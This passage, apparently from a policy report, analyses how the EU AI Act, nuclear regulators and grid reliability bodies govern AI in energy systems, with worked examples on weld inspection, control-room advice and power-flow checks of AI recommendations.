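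After an accident, a court could treat the guidance as evidence of what a careful company should have known. If an attacker had entered through a supplier's permanent connection, the company would struggle to argue that the danger was unforeseeable, because nine government agencies had described it. Insurers could act sooner by asking about AI inventories, supplier access and manual fallback before they set a premium. A higher premium may do more than voluntary guidance to persuade a company to pay for a one-way link.

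## Energy systems under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, is both binding and specific to AI, unlike the American rules and guidance. Its main safety duties apply only to systems classed as high-risk, and the first of these duties take effect in December 2027. Some AI in gas and electricity networks will be in that class, but most AI in oil production and refining probably will not.

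The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops an AI system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. An operating company that builds and uses its own model is both provider and deployer.

### Two routes to high-risk status

The infrastructure route covers AI used as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity, or in managing road traffic or critical digital infrastructure. The product route covers AI that is itself a regulated product or a safety component of one. The Act lists the relevant product laws, including those on machinery, pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres. This route applies only if the product law requires a third-party assessment.

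The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, treats a component as a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers them. The provider defines the intended purpose, so the first test depends largely on what the provider writes in its manuals and sales material.

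The amendments also exclude AI used solely for non-safety aspects of optimisation, efficiency or automation. However, the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) keeps the failure test for these tools. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the example of a household gas appliance. AI that makes the appliance burn gas more efficiently has no safety purpose, but it is still a safety component if a fault could cause an explosion or produce carbon monoxide.

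The European Commission takes a narrower view for infrastructure in the same draft. It would count AI only if the AI directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity, and it asks companies to consider whether a backup system would prevent the harm. It would also limit the infrastructure route to companies that a member state has formally identified as critical. The law firm McCann FitzGerald calls this "a narrow gateway" in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. A court could find the Commission's view too narrow, because the Act's failure test applies to both routes and its definition of critical infrastructure covers assets needed for an essential service, whoever runs them.

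A supplier may not know whether its customer is on a member state's list, because that status can be confidential. The Commission says the supplier can meet the high-risk requirements anyway, or the buyer can require this in the contract without giving a reason.

Providers on the infrastructure route can also claim an exemption for systems that pose no significant risk. The system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions, or prepare for a later assessment. The provider judges whether its system qualifies, and must document that judgement and register the system. Software that files inspection reports by date could qualify, but software that ranks them by urgency could not, because ranking influences the decision. Having a person approve the output does not make a system exempt.

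### Four systems classified

A gas distribution company might use AI to control the pressure in a city's pipes. This controller is probably high-risk if the supplier sells it as protection against excess pressure and the company counts as critical. The Commission gives the similar example of an AI pressure sensor in a water network. The controller's status is less clear if the supplier sells it as a way to reduce leakage. A wrong valve setting could still burst a pipe, but under the draft, an independent valve that shuts off the gas at a fixed pressure would count against high-risk status.

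That reasoning resembles the reasoning used in process safety, but it holds only if the valve works. A supplier that relies on records as inaccurate as those at Geismar could misclassify its controller in good faith.

The Commission places tools that forecast electricity demand outside the high-risk class because other equipment handles the core safety functions. It also excludes tools that forecast grid imbalances because it sees no direct link to harm, though it accepts that a bad forecast can affect grid stability. It includes AI that detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdown, but excludes a tool that warns of coming outages, partly because a person decides what to do. That reason is hard to reconcile with the Commission's general position that human involvement does not affect whether a use is on the high-risk list.

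The Commission's treatment of inspection robots is also questionable. It excludes robots that patrol heating plants because they can only detect problems, but its own list of protective functions starts with detecting dangerous situations. A company that relied on such a robot to find gas leaks would still have good reason to treat it as a safety barrier.

A refinery column controller is almost certainly outside the infrastructure route. The draft excludes the whole oil subsector, including production, refining, storage and pipelines, but it includes the production and treatment of natural gas. If a plant like Fadhili were in the EU, its AI agents could therefore be high-risk. The same agents running an amine unit in an oil refinery would not be, although hydrogen sulphide is just as poisonous there. The Act's list is based on services that the public depends on, which is a poor guide to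 where a major accident could happen.

The product route might still apply to the column controller, because the column is pressure equipment. That route requires the AI to be part of the product, or intended to be. A controller like the one in Yokkaichi probably does not count as part of the vessel, because it runs in the plant's control system and engineers train it for an existing column. This is uncertain, however, because the Commission says that software sold as an add-on or remote service can qualify. The route would apply much more clearly if a manufacturer sold a vessel with an AI function that shut off the heat.

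Automated drilling is the hardest to classify. The infrastructure route does not cover drilling for oil. It might cover drilling for gas, since gas production is on the list, but many wells produce both, and the rig often belongs to a contractor that supplies no gas. Conventional automation that only follows rules written by engineers is not AI under the Act, which would exclude much of Novos. Norway's qualification rule covers both AI and conventional automation.

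### What the machinery route catches

The EU's Machinery Regulation excludes machinery installed on mobile offshore units, so it does not cover drilling equipment on a rig like Askepott. On land and on fixed platforms, it requires third-party assessment of safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. This would cover, for example, a camera system that uses machine learning to stop a pipe-handling machine when someone walks too close. Such systems mainly protect workers from moving equipment, and few would prevent a blowout.

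In July 2026 the EU exempted machinery from direct application of the Act's high-risk duties. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the Act's technical requirements and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. They need not reflect the Act's article on deployers, so a company that uses an AI pipe-handling machine would have to find its own duties in workplace and plant-safety law.

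### What high-risk status demands

| Duty | Provider | Deployer | Nearest process-safety duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks throughout the system's life | Follow the instructions, and suspend use if the system presents a risk | HAZOP and risk reduction for the whole plant |
| Logs | Make the system record events automatically | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Records that let investigators reconstruct an accident |
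| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Assign competent, trained people with the authority to act | Staffing, training, drills and human factors studies |
| Accuracy and robustness | State the accuracy, and protect against errors, faults and attacks | Monitor performance, and supply suitable data where it controls the input | Technology qualification, and SILs for safety functions |
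| Serious incidents | Report to the authorities, normally within 15 days | Inform the provider and the authorities | Reporting of accidents and dangerous near misses |

The Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds set in advance. Equinor had no such criteria for how drillers would work with Novos, a weakness this rule would have exposed. But the Act does not specify the thresholds, so a gas company and its supplier could still set a lenient one, much as they could under Havtil's letter. Providers on the infrastructure route also assess their own compliance, since the only listed uses that may need an outside assessor are biometric.

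The Act usefully makes the supplier responsible for designing a system that people can supervise. The deployer must provide the people to supervise it, but the Act sets no limit on how many alarms or systems one person may handle. A company would still need the workload studies and simulator tests that Havtil looked for at Yggdrasil. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system, but this duty is weaker than Norwegian workers' right to take part in the project.

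The Act requires reports of incidents that cause death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, but not of near misses. For example, it would not require a report if an AI system missed a kick and the driller caught it in time. The Act would therefore do little to close the gap in AI incident reporting in petroleum.

Providers and deployers must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, even outside the high-risk class. The July amendments clarify that they need not guarantee any particular level of understanding. The duty applies to refineries as well as gas networks.

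### Later dates and unfinished guidance

The high-risk duties were due to start applying on 2 August 2026. The amendments took effect six days earlier and moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the infrastructure route and 2 August 2028 for the product route. Standards that would help companies comply were late, and so were the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards arrive.

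A provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. Without one, the provider has to work out its own method of complying and defend it. The technical safety standards that ISO and IEC are now preparing could inform that work, but they do not automatically create this presumption.

The Commission published its draft classification guidelines on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. It planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026). Examples such as the outage-warning tool could still change, and even the final guidelines will not be binding.

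Many systems may never come under the high-risk duties. If a provider sells a high-risk system before the relevant date, the Act applies to it only if the design changes significantly afterwards. The provider can keep selling new units of the same type and model on the same terms. Critics quoted in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) warn that this gives companies a reason to rush risky systems to market. Control systems often stay in service for decades, so the effect on the energy sector could be long-lasting.

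Retraining is a difficult case here, as it is under the American change-control rules. If a supplier retrains a gas-pressure controller every month, someone has to decide when the updates add up to a significant change in design.

Norway is outside the EU but adopts much of its law through the European Economic Area (EEA) agreement. The government published a draft AI Act on 30 June 2025 and proposed the communications authority, Nkom, as coordinating supervisor, according to Simonsen Vogt Wiig's *Norway's new AI Act*. The Norwegian Government's *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway* set a target of late summer 2026 for the law to take effect. According to an undated note on Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU law, the EU Act is not yet part of the EEA agreement and the date for Norway's law is unsettled. For now, Norwegian petroleum companies should plan around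 Havtil's existing rules.

### Duplication and the reach to suppliers

Many of the Act's duties overlap with process-safety law. A gas company that builds its own pressure controller could have to write two risk assessments for the same valve, each for a separate authority. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues more generally that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the July amendments mostly provided more time.

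The EU accepted part of the argument about duplication when it moved machinery to a separate regulation. The Commission must also decide by 2 August 2027 where other product laws protect people well enough to limit the Act's duties. This relief covers only the product route, so it does not help the gas company, whose overlapping duties come from the infrastructure route and plant-safety law. The Act does allow the company to include the AI assessment in its existing safety management system, which can reduce the work.

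Plant-safety law and the EU AI Act mostly bind different companies. Plant-safety law binds the operating company, which has to get information from its suppliers by contract. That can be hard, as KCA Deutag found with NOV's analysis of Novos. Under the AI Act, a provider of a high-risk system must tell its customers how accurate the system is and where it is likely to fail, and it answers directly to the authorities if it does not.

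The Act can also impose duties on a supplier whose product was not originally high-risk. If a gas company turns an ordinary optimiser into a safety component, the company becomes the provider, and the original supplier must give it technical documents, disclose known failure modes and allow access for testing. The supplier is exempt if it has clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system, which gives suppliers of industrial software an incentive to include this restriction in every manual.

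The reply is convincing for gas and electricity, where the duties will apply to at least some suppliers. It is much weaker for oil, because the Act would probably not have helped KCA Deutag. Oil companies will still have to use their contracts to obtain documents, information about failure modes and access for testing.

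## Approval of AI in nuclear plants

Under most of the rules described so far, a company decides whether its AI is ready, and an inspector may question the decision later. A nuclear plant, however, cannot run without a licence, and its operator needs the regulator's permission before making certain changes. Britain and the United States regulate AI in nuclear plants through these existing approvals and have no separate licence for it.

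### Britain's trial run

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear safety regulator, expects a company's safety case to show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. HSE applies a similar test elsewhere, and under both tests it is unclear how much evidence is enough for AI. ONR and the Environment Agency have therefore twice run a regulatory sandbox, in which regulators and companies work through a proposed use of AI before anyone applies for permission.

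ONR's *Outcomes of nuclear AI regulatory sandbox pilot published* (2023) describes the 2023 pilot as the first of its kind in nuclear regulation. The pilot covered plant maintenance and robots in confined spaces. The second sandbox, described in ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), ran from September 2025 to March 2026 and looked at inspection and waste handling in more detail. HSE worked on the weld inspection case with ONR and the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator, and contributed to the final report.

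| Application | What the AI does | What checks it | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weld inspection (Rolls-Royce Submarines, Hinkley Point C) | Finds defects in radiographs and decides which ones need action | A radiographer reviews all films with actionable defects and a sample of the rest | Target: finds 90% of actionable defects, shown with 95% confidence |
| Waste sludge (Sellafield, Nuclear Restoration Services) | Judges from video how runny the sludge is and advises how far to fill a container | Qualified staff decide | Target: correct for at least two drops of sludge in every three |
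| Waste sorting (the same two companies) | Picks out particular items by sight | A gamma detector measures the items the AI picks | About 80% detection so far; the manual process sends no waste to the wrong category |

Each of these models does a single task and stops learning before anyone uses it. The participants drafted a mock assurance case for each application around three claims: that the company has defined the requirements well enough, that the system meets them at the start, and that it will continue to meet them.

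The weld case shows how much evidence those claims need. To demonstrate 90% detection with 95% confidence, a company must test the AI on at least 29 different defects without a miss, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. Nuclear welders make few serious defects, so even 29 can be hard to find. ONR therefore wants companies to consider early whether synthetic images or data from other applications would be suitable. The developers have also trained and tested the models only on images of defects, so the tests do not measure how often the AI would reject sound welds, which make up nearly all welds.

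The radiographer's sample gives limited protection. Suppose 10,000 welds include 100 actionable defects, and the AI finds 90. If the radiographer rechecks a tenth of the films the AI has cleared, she should see about one of the ten missed defects. If the AI's detection rate fell to 70%, she would see about three, an increase that could easily be chance. The company would learn more by regularly feeding the AI old films with known defects and counting how many it finds.

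Waste sorting has a similar weakness. The gamma detector can reject an item that the AI picked wrongly, but in ONR's description of the design, it checks only the items the AI has identified. If the AI detected 80% of items, it would miss one in five, and something else would have to find those.

For the third claim, the company should have a method for deciding which changes could affect the inputs, the model's behaviour or the safety functions that depend on it. ONR does not expect the company to revalidate the whole system after every change, but using the same AI for a different job does require revalidation. ONR also suggests starting with strict controls and relaxing them as operating experience accumulates, which works only if the company has designed the facility so that the controls can be changed.

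ONR found no fundamental reason why these applications would be incompatible with existing regulation. This result is modest because nobody submitted a real safety case, the sludge model had no training data yet, and in some cases other steps in the work would partly make up for the AI's mistakes. Because the project's stated aim was to accelerate the use of AI, and the government funded it on that basis, it matters that a separate team will assess any real application and that the findings are not a formal regulatory position. ONR (2026) plans to review progress with the companies after a year.

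### Arguing for the whole system

ONR also commissioned Adelard, a British safety consultancy, to study how a company could argue that a system containing AI is safe. The study, *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), recommends analysing the whole system before the AI component, which is hard to analyse or test on its own.

Adelard's approach puts more weight on the parts engineers can analyse. The company asks how much AI failure the system can tolerate, which automatic monitors could intervene, and whether people could recognise and correct the failure. For the welds, the argument might rest on a later pressure test that would expose a leak whatever the AI had decided. The company would then have to show that the test finds the kinds of defect the AI tends to miss.

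The study mostly assumes models that stop learning before use, because Adelard, like the IET, sees little prospect of assuring one that keeps learning. According to ONR's summary of its latest research, AI combined with conventional technology can work in a wide range of nuclear applications, but researchers have not yet found suitable ways to assure safety where an AI failure could cause serious harm. There are early signs that careful system design may be enough for some of these harder cases.

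AI-written code can also enter a plant without appearing in any of these arguments. Adelard expects off-the-shelf products to contain more and more code written by language models. A company could exclude AI from its safety systems and still buy a conventional controller that an AI helped to program, so it needs to ask suppliers how they wrote and tested the software.

### When an American plant needs permission

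Every American nuclear plant has a safety analysis report, which describes its equipment, the accidents its designers considered and how the plant would handle them. Under the eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, this report is the basis for deciding which changes need permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

The company first checks whether the change would alter the technical specifications, the operating requirements incorporated in its licence. If so, it needs a licence amendment. Otherwise it asks whether the change affects equipment or procedures in the safety report, including the actions the report assumes staff will take and how quickly. The company then needs an amendment if the change would do any of the following:

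- Cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident, the likelihood of a malfunction in important equipment, or the consequences of either.
- Make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a different result from those already analysed.
- Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material.
- Depart from the methods of analysis in the safety report.

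If none of these applies, the company can go ahead. It must keep a written evaluation of its reasons and send the NRC a summary at least every two years, so the NRC may first hear of a change long after the company has made it.

Suppose a company wants to give control-room staff an AI tool that reads the instruments after a fault and recommends what to do. The safety report assumes that staff will start a backup cooling pump within 30 minutes of an alarm. If staff diagnose the fault themselves before consulting the tool, the company might reasonably conclude that the tool changes nothing in the report. But if they wait for the tool's recommendation, the tool affects an action and a response time that the report relies on.

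The company must then judge whether the tool makes failure more likely. Suppose staff now fail to start the pump 1% of the time. Good advice halves that rate to 0.5%, but bad advice raises it to 20%. The overall failure rate rises to about 1.5% if the tool is right in 95% of cases, and falls to 0.7% if it is right in 99%. In this example, the tool makes the plant safer only if it is wrong in fewer than about 2.6% of real faults, and there are too few real faults to measure that.

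The American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators acknowledged this problem in joint principles published in September 2024. FedScoop's *NRC report pushes nuclear sector on monitoring and boundaries for AI use* quotes them as saying that "no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component". The company could instead assume that the tool gives the worst plausible advice, and show that staff would catch the error using separate instruments and the written procedure. It would also have to consider new kinds of failure. If the report assumes that a fault disables one of two pumps, but bad advice could lead staff to stop both, the result is different and the company needs permission.

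The NRC proposed loosening the rule in July 2026. Under the proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a company could show that a change increases risk only minimally by calculating how much it alters the frequency of reactor core damage and of large early radioactive releases. This would not help much with the advisory tool, because the risk model must fully cover the proposed change, and the company would still need to estimate how often the tool misleads people.

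A second proposal, which could matter more for AI, would let companies change their safety analysis methods without asking each time if the NRC had approved their programme for checking those methods. This resembles the bounded update procedure for the refinery furnace. The proposal would apply to models used in safety calculations, but would not let a company freely update a tool that advises staff. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that NRC chairman Ho Nieh expected the Commission to review a final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

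### Gaps in the American guidance

In October 2024, the NRC published a review of its regulations and more than 500 guides. It identified 71 guides with potential gaps. Some are written on the assumption that a person will carry out a task, for example, and some testing programmes may leave out AI. The NRC also found that existing AI standards from professional societies do not readily fill the gaps.

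Dennis (2025), an NRC data scientist, reported in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* that NRC staff preferred new guidance suited to each use, such as a handbook for inspectors. Staff ranked new regulations and making no changes among the least desirable options. Dennis acknowledged that without guidance, applicants and reviewers both struggle to judge whether an application is complete.

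In November 2026 the NRC still described its framework as "generally sufficient" but said some areas might benefit from clarification. (Following an executive order in September, the agency now calls AI "super intelligence", but NRC's *Super Intelligence* explains that the term covers the same technologies.) The framework may be sufficient in that no rule prevents a company from applying, but the company with the advisory tool would still not know what evidence the NRC would accept.

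In their joint principles, the three regulators recommend designing AI as small modules with defined functions, so that a fault stays in one place, and using conventional systems to limit each module's inputs and outputs. They also want continuous monitoring and diverse, isolated backups. They sort applications by how independently the AI acts and how much harm its failure could do. ONR's second sandbox was meant to help companies move gradually from the least demanding uses towards the middle of that range.

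The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) guide to deploying AI in nuclear power covers data, managing AI throughout its life, explainability and the human interface. ONR cites the guide and notes that there are few examples of AI in live nuclear operations, especially in support of safety functions. In April 2026, ONR was chairing the preparation of a second IAEA document, on safety and security.

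### Document search at Diablo Canyon

In late 2024 the utility Pacific Gas and Electric announced that staff at Diablo Canyon, its nuclear plant in California, would use an AI tool from the start-up Atomic Canyon to search technical documents. The utility presented it as a way to find information faster, with no role in running the reactors.

A company could introduce a document-search tool without NRC permission under the agency's test for changes, because searching for a document does not alter the equipment, the procedures in the safety report or the time staff have to respond. The company would have to apply the test again if the tool began recommending actions to control-room staff.

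Document search can still influence safety decisions. An engineer deciding whether a new valve needs NRC approval has to find the relevant calculations, past commitments and design limits. If there are 20 such documents and an AI search tool has an independent 95% chance of finding each one, it has only a 36% chance of finding them all. The missing document may be the one that shows the valve needs approval. A tool that did not itself need approval could then lead the engineer to install the valve without it.

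Manual searches also miss documents, and an experienced engineer will notice some of the gaps. To reduce the risk of missing documents, the company can test the tool on past evaluations for which the company already knows the full list of documents. A second reviewer could also search without the tool. Summaries need more care than search results because they may omit a document's date or conditions.

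### What approval costs

Delaying approval of useful AI postpones its benefits. ONR's report gives estimated savings of £100 million to £500 million for the sludge application and more than £400 million for waste sorting, which could also keep people away from radioactive material. Regulators who block a useful update rarely have to answer for the harm it would have prevented. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), written for the British government, blames high costs and delays partly on a system that punishes failure but cannot reward success.

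Suppose an update to the weld inspector would find 95 of the year's 100 actionable defects, where the present version finds 90. Delaying the update for a year's review would let five more defects through. But if the update is faulty and finds only 80, installing it at once would let ten more through. On these figures, a year's review is worthwhile only if more than a third of updates are faulty. A few weeks of testing would catch many of the faulty updates and delay the good ones much less. The balance is different for the tool that advises control-room staff, because one bad recommendation could contribute to a major accident, and slightly better recommendations would not make up for that, however many there were.

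Reviewers also need the time and knowledge to do the work. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule* reports unusually high staff losses at the NRC and a White House budget proposal to cut nearly 200 more jobs. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the people leaving were the most senior and experienced. If these losses continue, approval could become both slower and less thorough.

The strongest part of the American system may be that a company must evaluate a change in writing before making it, even when the change needs no approval. The company has to decide whether the change is acceptable and explain why. The weakness is that the company assesses its own change, as Vår Energi did with Novos and Drilltronics.

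For AI that changes often, the regulator would do best to approve the first version together with a procedure for updating it within set limits. ONR's advice on revalidation suggests this approach but leaves each company to propose the limits.

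## AI in electricity grid control rooms

A grid company in North America or Britain can generally put an AI tool in its control room without prior approval, whereas a nuclear plant needs its regulator's permission for some changes. The grid company is still responsible for what happens on the grid.

### Seconds, minutes and hours

Power lines store almost no energy, so generation has to match demand at every moment. When a large power station fails, the grid's frequency starts to fall at once, and people are too slow to help in the first few seconds. Relays disconnect a faulty line in about a tenth of a second, and other power stations and batteries raise their output automatically. Meanwhile, control-room staff can do little more than work out what has happened and judge whether the automatic response is enough.

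Control room operators' decisions matter most in the minutes after a disturbance. They can move generation from one power station to another, switch lines in or out, correct the voltage, or cut off some customers to keep supplying the rest. During a winter storm in February 2021, the grid frequency in Texas fell so low that generators would have begun disconnecting automatically after nine minutes. Operators ordered large power cuts, and the frequency recovered with less than five minutes to spare.

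Over several hours, staff decide which power stations to start, how much spare capacity to keep ready, and whether a maintenance crew may take a line out of service. These decisions depend on forecasts, and a poor forecast at noon can leave staff with few options by evening.

A local error can spread because the power from a lost line moves immediately to the remaining lines. If one of those overloads, it may disconnect too and push more power onto the others. The grid can collapse this way even when every relay works as designed. *NESO's North Hyde report*, the UK government's response to an inquiry into a British substation fire, attributes the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal to a series of cascading events and voltage problems rather than a single failure. Staff who doubt an AI tool's output can't shut the grid down to be safe, because a blackout is the accident they are trying to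 prevent.

### Certified staff and registered companies

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards for the continent's main grids. It registers companies by what they do, such as running transmission lines or balancing supply and demand, and each company must meet the standards for its role. In the United States, penalties can exceed $1 million a day for each violation.

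NERC standards require companies to fill the main control-room positions with people who hold a NERC certificate, earned by examination. A company that runs transmission lines must assess the state of its grid at least every 30 minutes, including what would happen if equipment failed. If exceeding an operating limit could start a cascade of outages, staff have at most 30 minutes to get back within it.

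These duties are the same whether or not an AI tool suggested the action. If a dispatcher follows the tool's advice and breaks a limit, the company has still violated the standard. NERC has no authority over a software supplier that does not own, run or use the grid, so the company can hold the supplier to account only through its contract.

A certified dispatcher understands the grid but may not be able to spot a bad recommendation with four minutes left to act. A dispatcher in that position may be making the decision in name only, and the automation experiments described earlier suggest that many would stop checking the tool's recommendations. Dispatchers also have a reason to follow the tool even when they doubt it, because after a blackout they could blame it for bad advice they had followed, while the logs would show if they had rejected good advice.

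No NERC standard appears to deal specifically with AI tools in control rooms. When the US Department of Energy asked about AI after a presidential order in October 2023, NERC's *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* focused on how AI could support reliability. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the company that runs most of the Texas grid, describes tools that improve forecasts and give staff recommendations to speed up decisions at critical moments. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states, was more cautious after its own trials. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that the benefits will take time and lists five needs that a company must meet before it can deploy and maintain AI.

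Texas RE (2026), one of the regional bodies that check compliance with NERC's standards, held a session in March on AI in grid operations and ways to reduce its risks. NERC acted more forcefully in 2026 on data centres as electricity customers. According to ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026), NERC issued an alert in May with seven actions that companies must take, after seeing large computing sites suddenly cut their demand or cause strong oscillations. By September, a compliance update from PJM (2026) included definitions for the owners and operators of such sites.

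The alert is also relevant to AI tools. When swings develop within seconds, staff have no time to consult a tool or override one. A model's training data probably includes no such swings if it was collected before these sites existed.

### Checking advice to switch out a line

Suppose a city receives 880 megawatts (MW) over three lines, called North, Middle and South. Power divides between the lines according to their impedance, which is roughly how strongly each one opposes the current. Middle has half the impedance of each of the others, so it carries half the power, or 440 MW, which is above its normal limit of 400 MW. It can carry 600 MW for 15 minutes, which gives staff time to act if another line fails. North and South each have a normal limit of 500 MW and a 15-minute limit of 750 MW.

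An AI tool recommends switching Middle out. Grid companies sometimes relieve congestion by opening a line this way, and it costs almost nothing. The usual alternative is to run a more expensive power station inside the city and import less.

Staff can test the advice with software that grid companies already have. A power-flow calculation uses the laws of physics to work out how much power each line will carry after the switch. A contingency check then repeats the calculation with each remaining line removed in turn.

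| Situation | North | Middle | South | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 220 MW | 440 MW | 220 MW | Middle is over its normal limit |
| Middle switched out | 440 MW | Out | 440 MW | Within normal limits |
| Middle switched out, then North fails | Failed | Out | 880 MW | South is over its 15-minute limit |
| 80 MW generated in the city instead | 200 MW | 400 MW | 200 MW | Within normal limits |
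| 80 MW generated in the city, then North fails | Failed | 533 MW | 267 MW | Within 15-minute limits |

The advice passes the first calculation but fails the second. With Middle out, one more failure would put 880 MW on South, and if South then disconnected, the city would lose all its imports. If 80 MW were generated in the city instead, the grid would also withstand the loss of Middle, with 400 MW on each of the other lines. If local power costs £40 more per megawatt-hour, this safer plan adds £3,200 an hour. A model trained to minimise cost within the normal limits would always choose the switch.

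Control room staff can reject an AI recommendation without knowing how the model produced it, because they have a trusted way to calculate what it would do to the grid. This makes grids better suited to AI advice than many process plants, where engineers have no equally trusted way to calculate what will happen next. The grid company could also run this check automatically and show staff only the recommendations that pass, though staff may then assume that those recommendations are safe.

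### What the check cannot catch

The calculation can approve an unsafe plan if its inputs are wrong. Suppose the day is hot and windless, so Middle cools poorly and can carry only 500 MW for 15 minutes, but the database still lists 600 MW. The plan to generate 80 MW in the city passes, but if North fails, Middle will carry 533 MW and overheat.

Grid companies use software called a state estimator to detect wrong measurements. It compares readings from across the grid and looks for ones that can't all be true, such as a line that appears to deliver more power than it receives. It would not find the wrong limit, because the limit is a number someone entered and no meter reading from the line conflicts with it.

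A state estimator can fail because of bad data. On 14 August 2003, the American Midwest grid coordinator's estimator stopped giving usable results because it had the wrong status for a line in Indiana. An analyst corrected the status but forgot to turn the automatic runs back on. The coordinator did not regain full use of the software until just before a blackout spread from Ohio to about 50 million people. NERC's standards now require companies to have a procedure for addressing the quality of the data used in their assessments.

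The contingency check also covers only the failures on its list. A grid with 10,000 lines, transformers and generators has 10,000 possible single failures but about 50 million pairs, so companies check selected pairs, such as two lines on the same towers, and can miss a combination that nobody thought likely.

The table shows only megawatts. A fuller power-flow calculation also gives the voltages, but staff need a separate simulation to see how generators would swing in the first seconds after a fault. Advice that passes the simpler tests could still contribute to a collapse like the one in Spain and Portugal.

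Each result also applies only to a single moment. The safer plan leaves Middle exactly at its normal limit, so if the city imports another 40 MW an hour later, the line will be overloaded again. Staff could run the check on the demand expected in an hour, but if the same AI produced that forecast, any error in it will affect both the advice and the check. The company should therefore take at least some of the check's inputs from another source, for example by using a second forecast or phoning the substation to confirm that a switch is open.

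### Ofgem's guidance for Britain

Ofgem regulates Britain's energy markets and networks. The second edition of its *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (May 2026) sets out good practice to supplement companies' licence conditions. Ofgem considers its current rules adequate for AI but may change its approach as the technology develops.

Like Adelard's study for the nuclear industry, Ofgem's guidance covers the whole system, not just the AI component. Ofgem suggests monitoring for drift with something independent, such as a conventional system, a digital twin or a different kind of AI. A power-flow check fits this advice well. Ofgem also warns that a poorly implemented system could shut equipment down when it shouldn't and set off a cascade, and that a black-box model's faults may look the same as normal operation. It asks companies to plan for staff who trust the AI too little or too much.

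The guidance lets each company decide how much evidence to gather, much as Havtil's letter does. It calls for testing "in a proportionate manner" but does not specify which control-room tools need a physical check or how often a tool may be wrong. If uncertainty remains after all the precautions, the organisation decides whether it can tolerate the risk. This arrangement is reasonable for a customer-service chatbot but weaker for a grid, because a cascading failure can black out the customers of companies that had no say in the decision.

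Ofgem is still working on the question of evidence. In June it published *AI assurance* (2026), which asks companies how they make sure their AI is safe, secure, fair and effective. According to Ofgem's *AI technical sandbox*, it has also decided to pilot a test environment where companies can try systems before using them live. In August, Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026) favoured "human-led, AI-assisted" decisions over autonomous ones, but those discussions were about investment decisions, which don't have to be made within minutes.

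The government's adviser on AI in clean energy expects AI to do more of the work. *AI deployment in electricity networks* (Yu, 2026) recommends moving to AI-enabled operation and planning, and setting up clear governance as systems become more autonomous.

### DNV on handing over control

DNV, which sells assurance services to energy companies, published *Managing AI system risk within energy networks through digital trust* in May 2026. The paper defines digital trust as justified confidence that a system will behave predictably, stay under control and serve the public interest throughout its life. It gives a lack of confidence in data, models and governance as one of the main reasons AI trials do not lead to everyday use.

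In OGN's interview *Digital trust will ‘unlock’ millions in stranded energy innovation capital*, Graham Faiz, who heads DNV's digital energy work in Britain and Ireland, says he would let an AI system take over control from people only when evidence shows that it is stable and stays within set limits. Someone must also monitor it and be able to override it. He says that if the system causes an outage, liability rests with whoever authorised its use and its level of autonomy, though suppliers and assurance providers may share it under their contracts. NERC's standards assign responsibility in much the same way.

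A human override helps only when staff have time to use it. They could cancel a line switch that the AI proposes ten minutes ahead, but not a battery command that takes effect in half a second. For fast actions, the company has to build limits into the equipment beforehand, as it already does with protective relays.

DNV's commercial interest matters most in its account of why trials fail. Based on "industry experience", Faiz estimates that tens to hundreds of millions of pounds may be tied up in technically feasible projects that never reached everyday use. Some of those projects may have saved too little money or fitted badly with old control systems, problems that more assurance would not have fixed. Faiz also wants independent firms to monitor AI systems continuously and sees a strong role for them in helping regulators. Ofgem would need to ask who pays those firms, since a firm that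 depends on a grid company for its next contract has a reason to be lenient.

### A solar forecast in daily use

Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO), which balances the national grid, uses a solar forecast from the start-up Open Climate Fix. The forecast combines weather forecasts, satellite images and live readings from solar panels. Xinhua's *Britain looks to AI to advance clean energy transition* (2026) reports, citing an independent review, that the forecast halved NESO's solar forecasting errors and saves £30 million a year on reserve, the spare capacity NESO pays to keep ready.

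The solar power forecast is advisory and does not control equipment. But the saving comes from holding less reserve, and that reserve also protects the grid.

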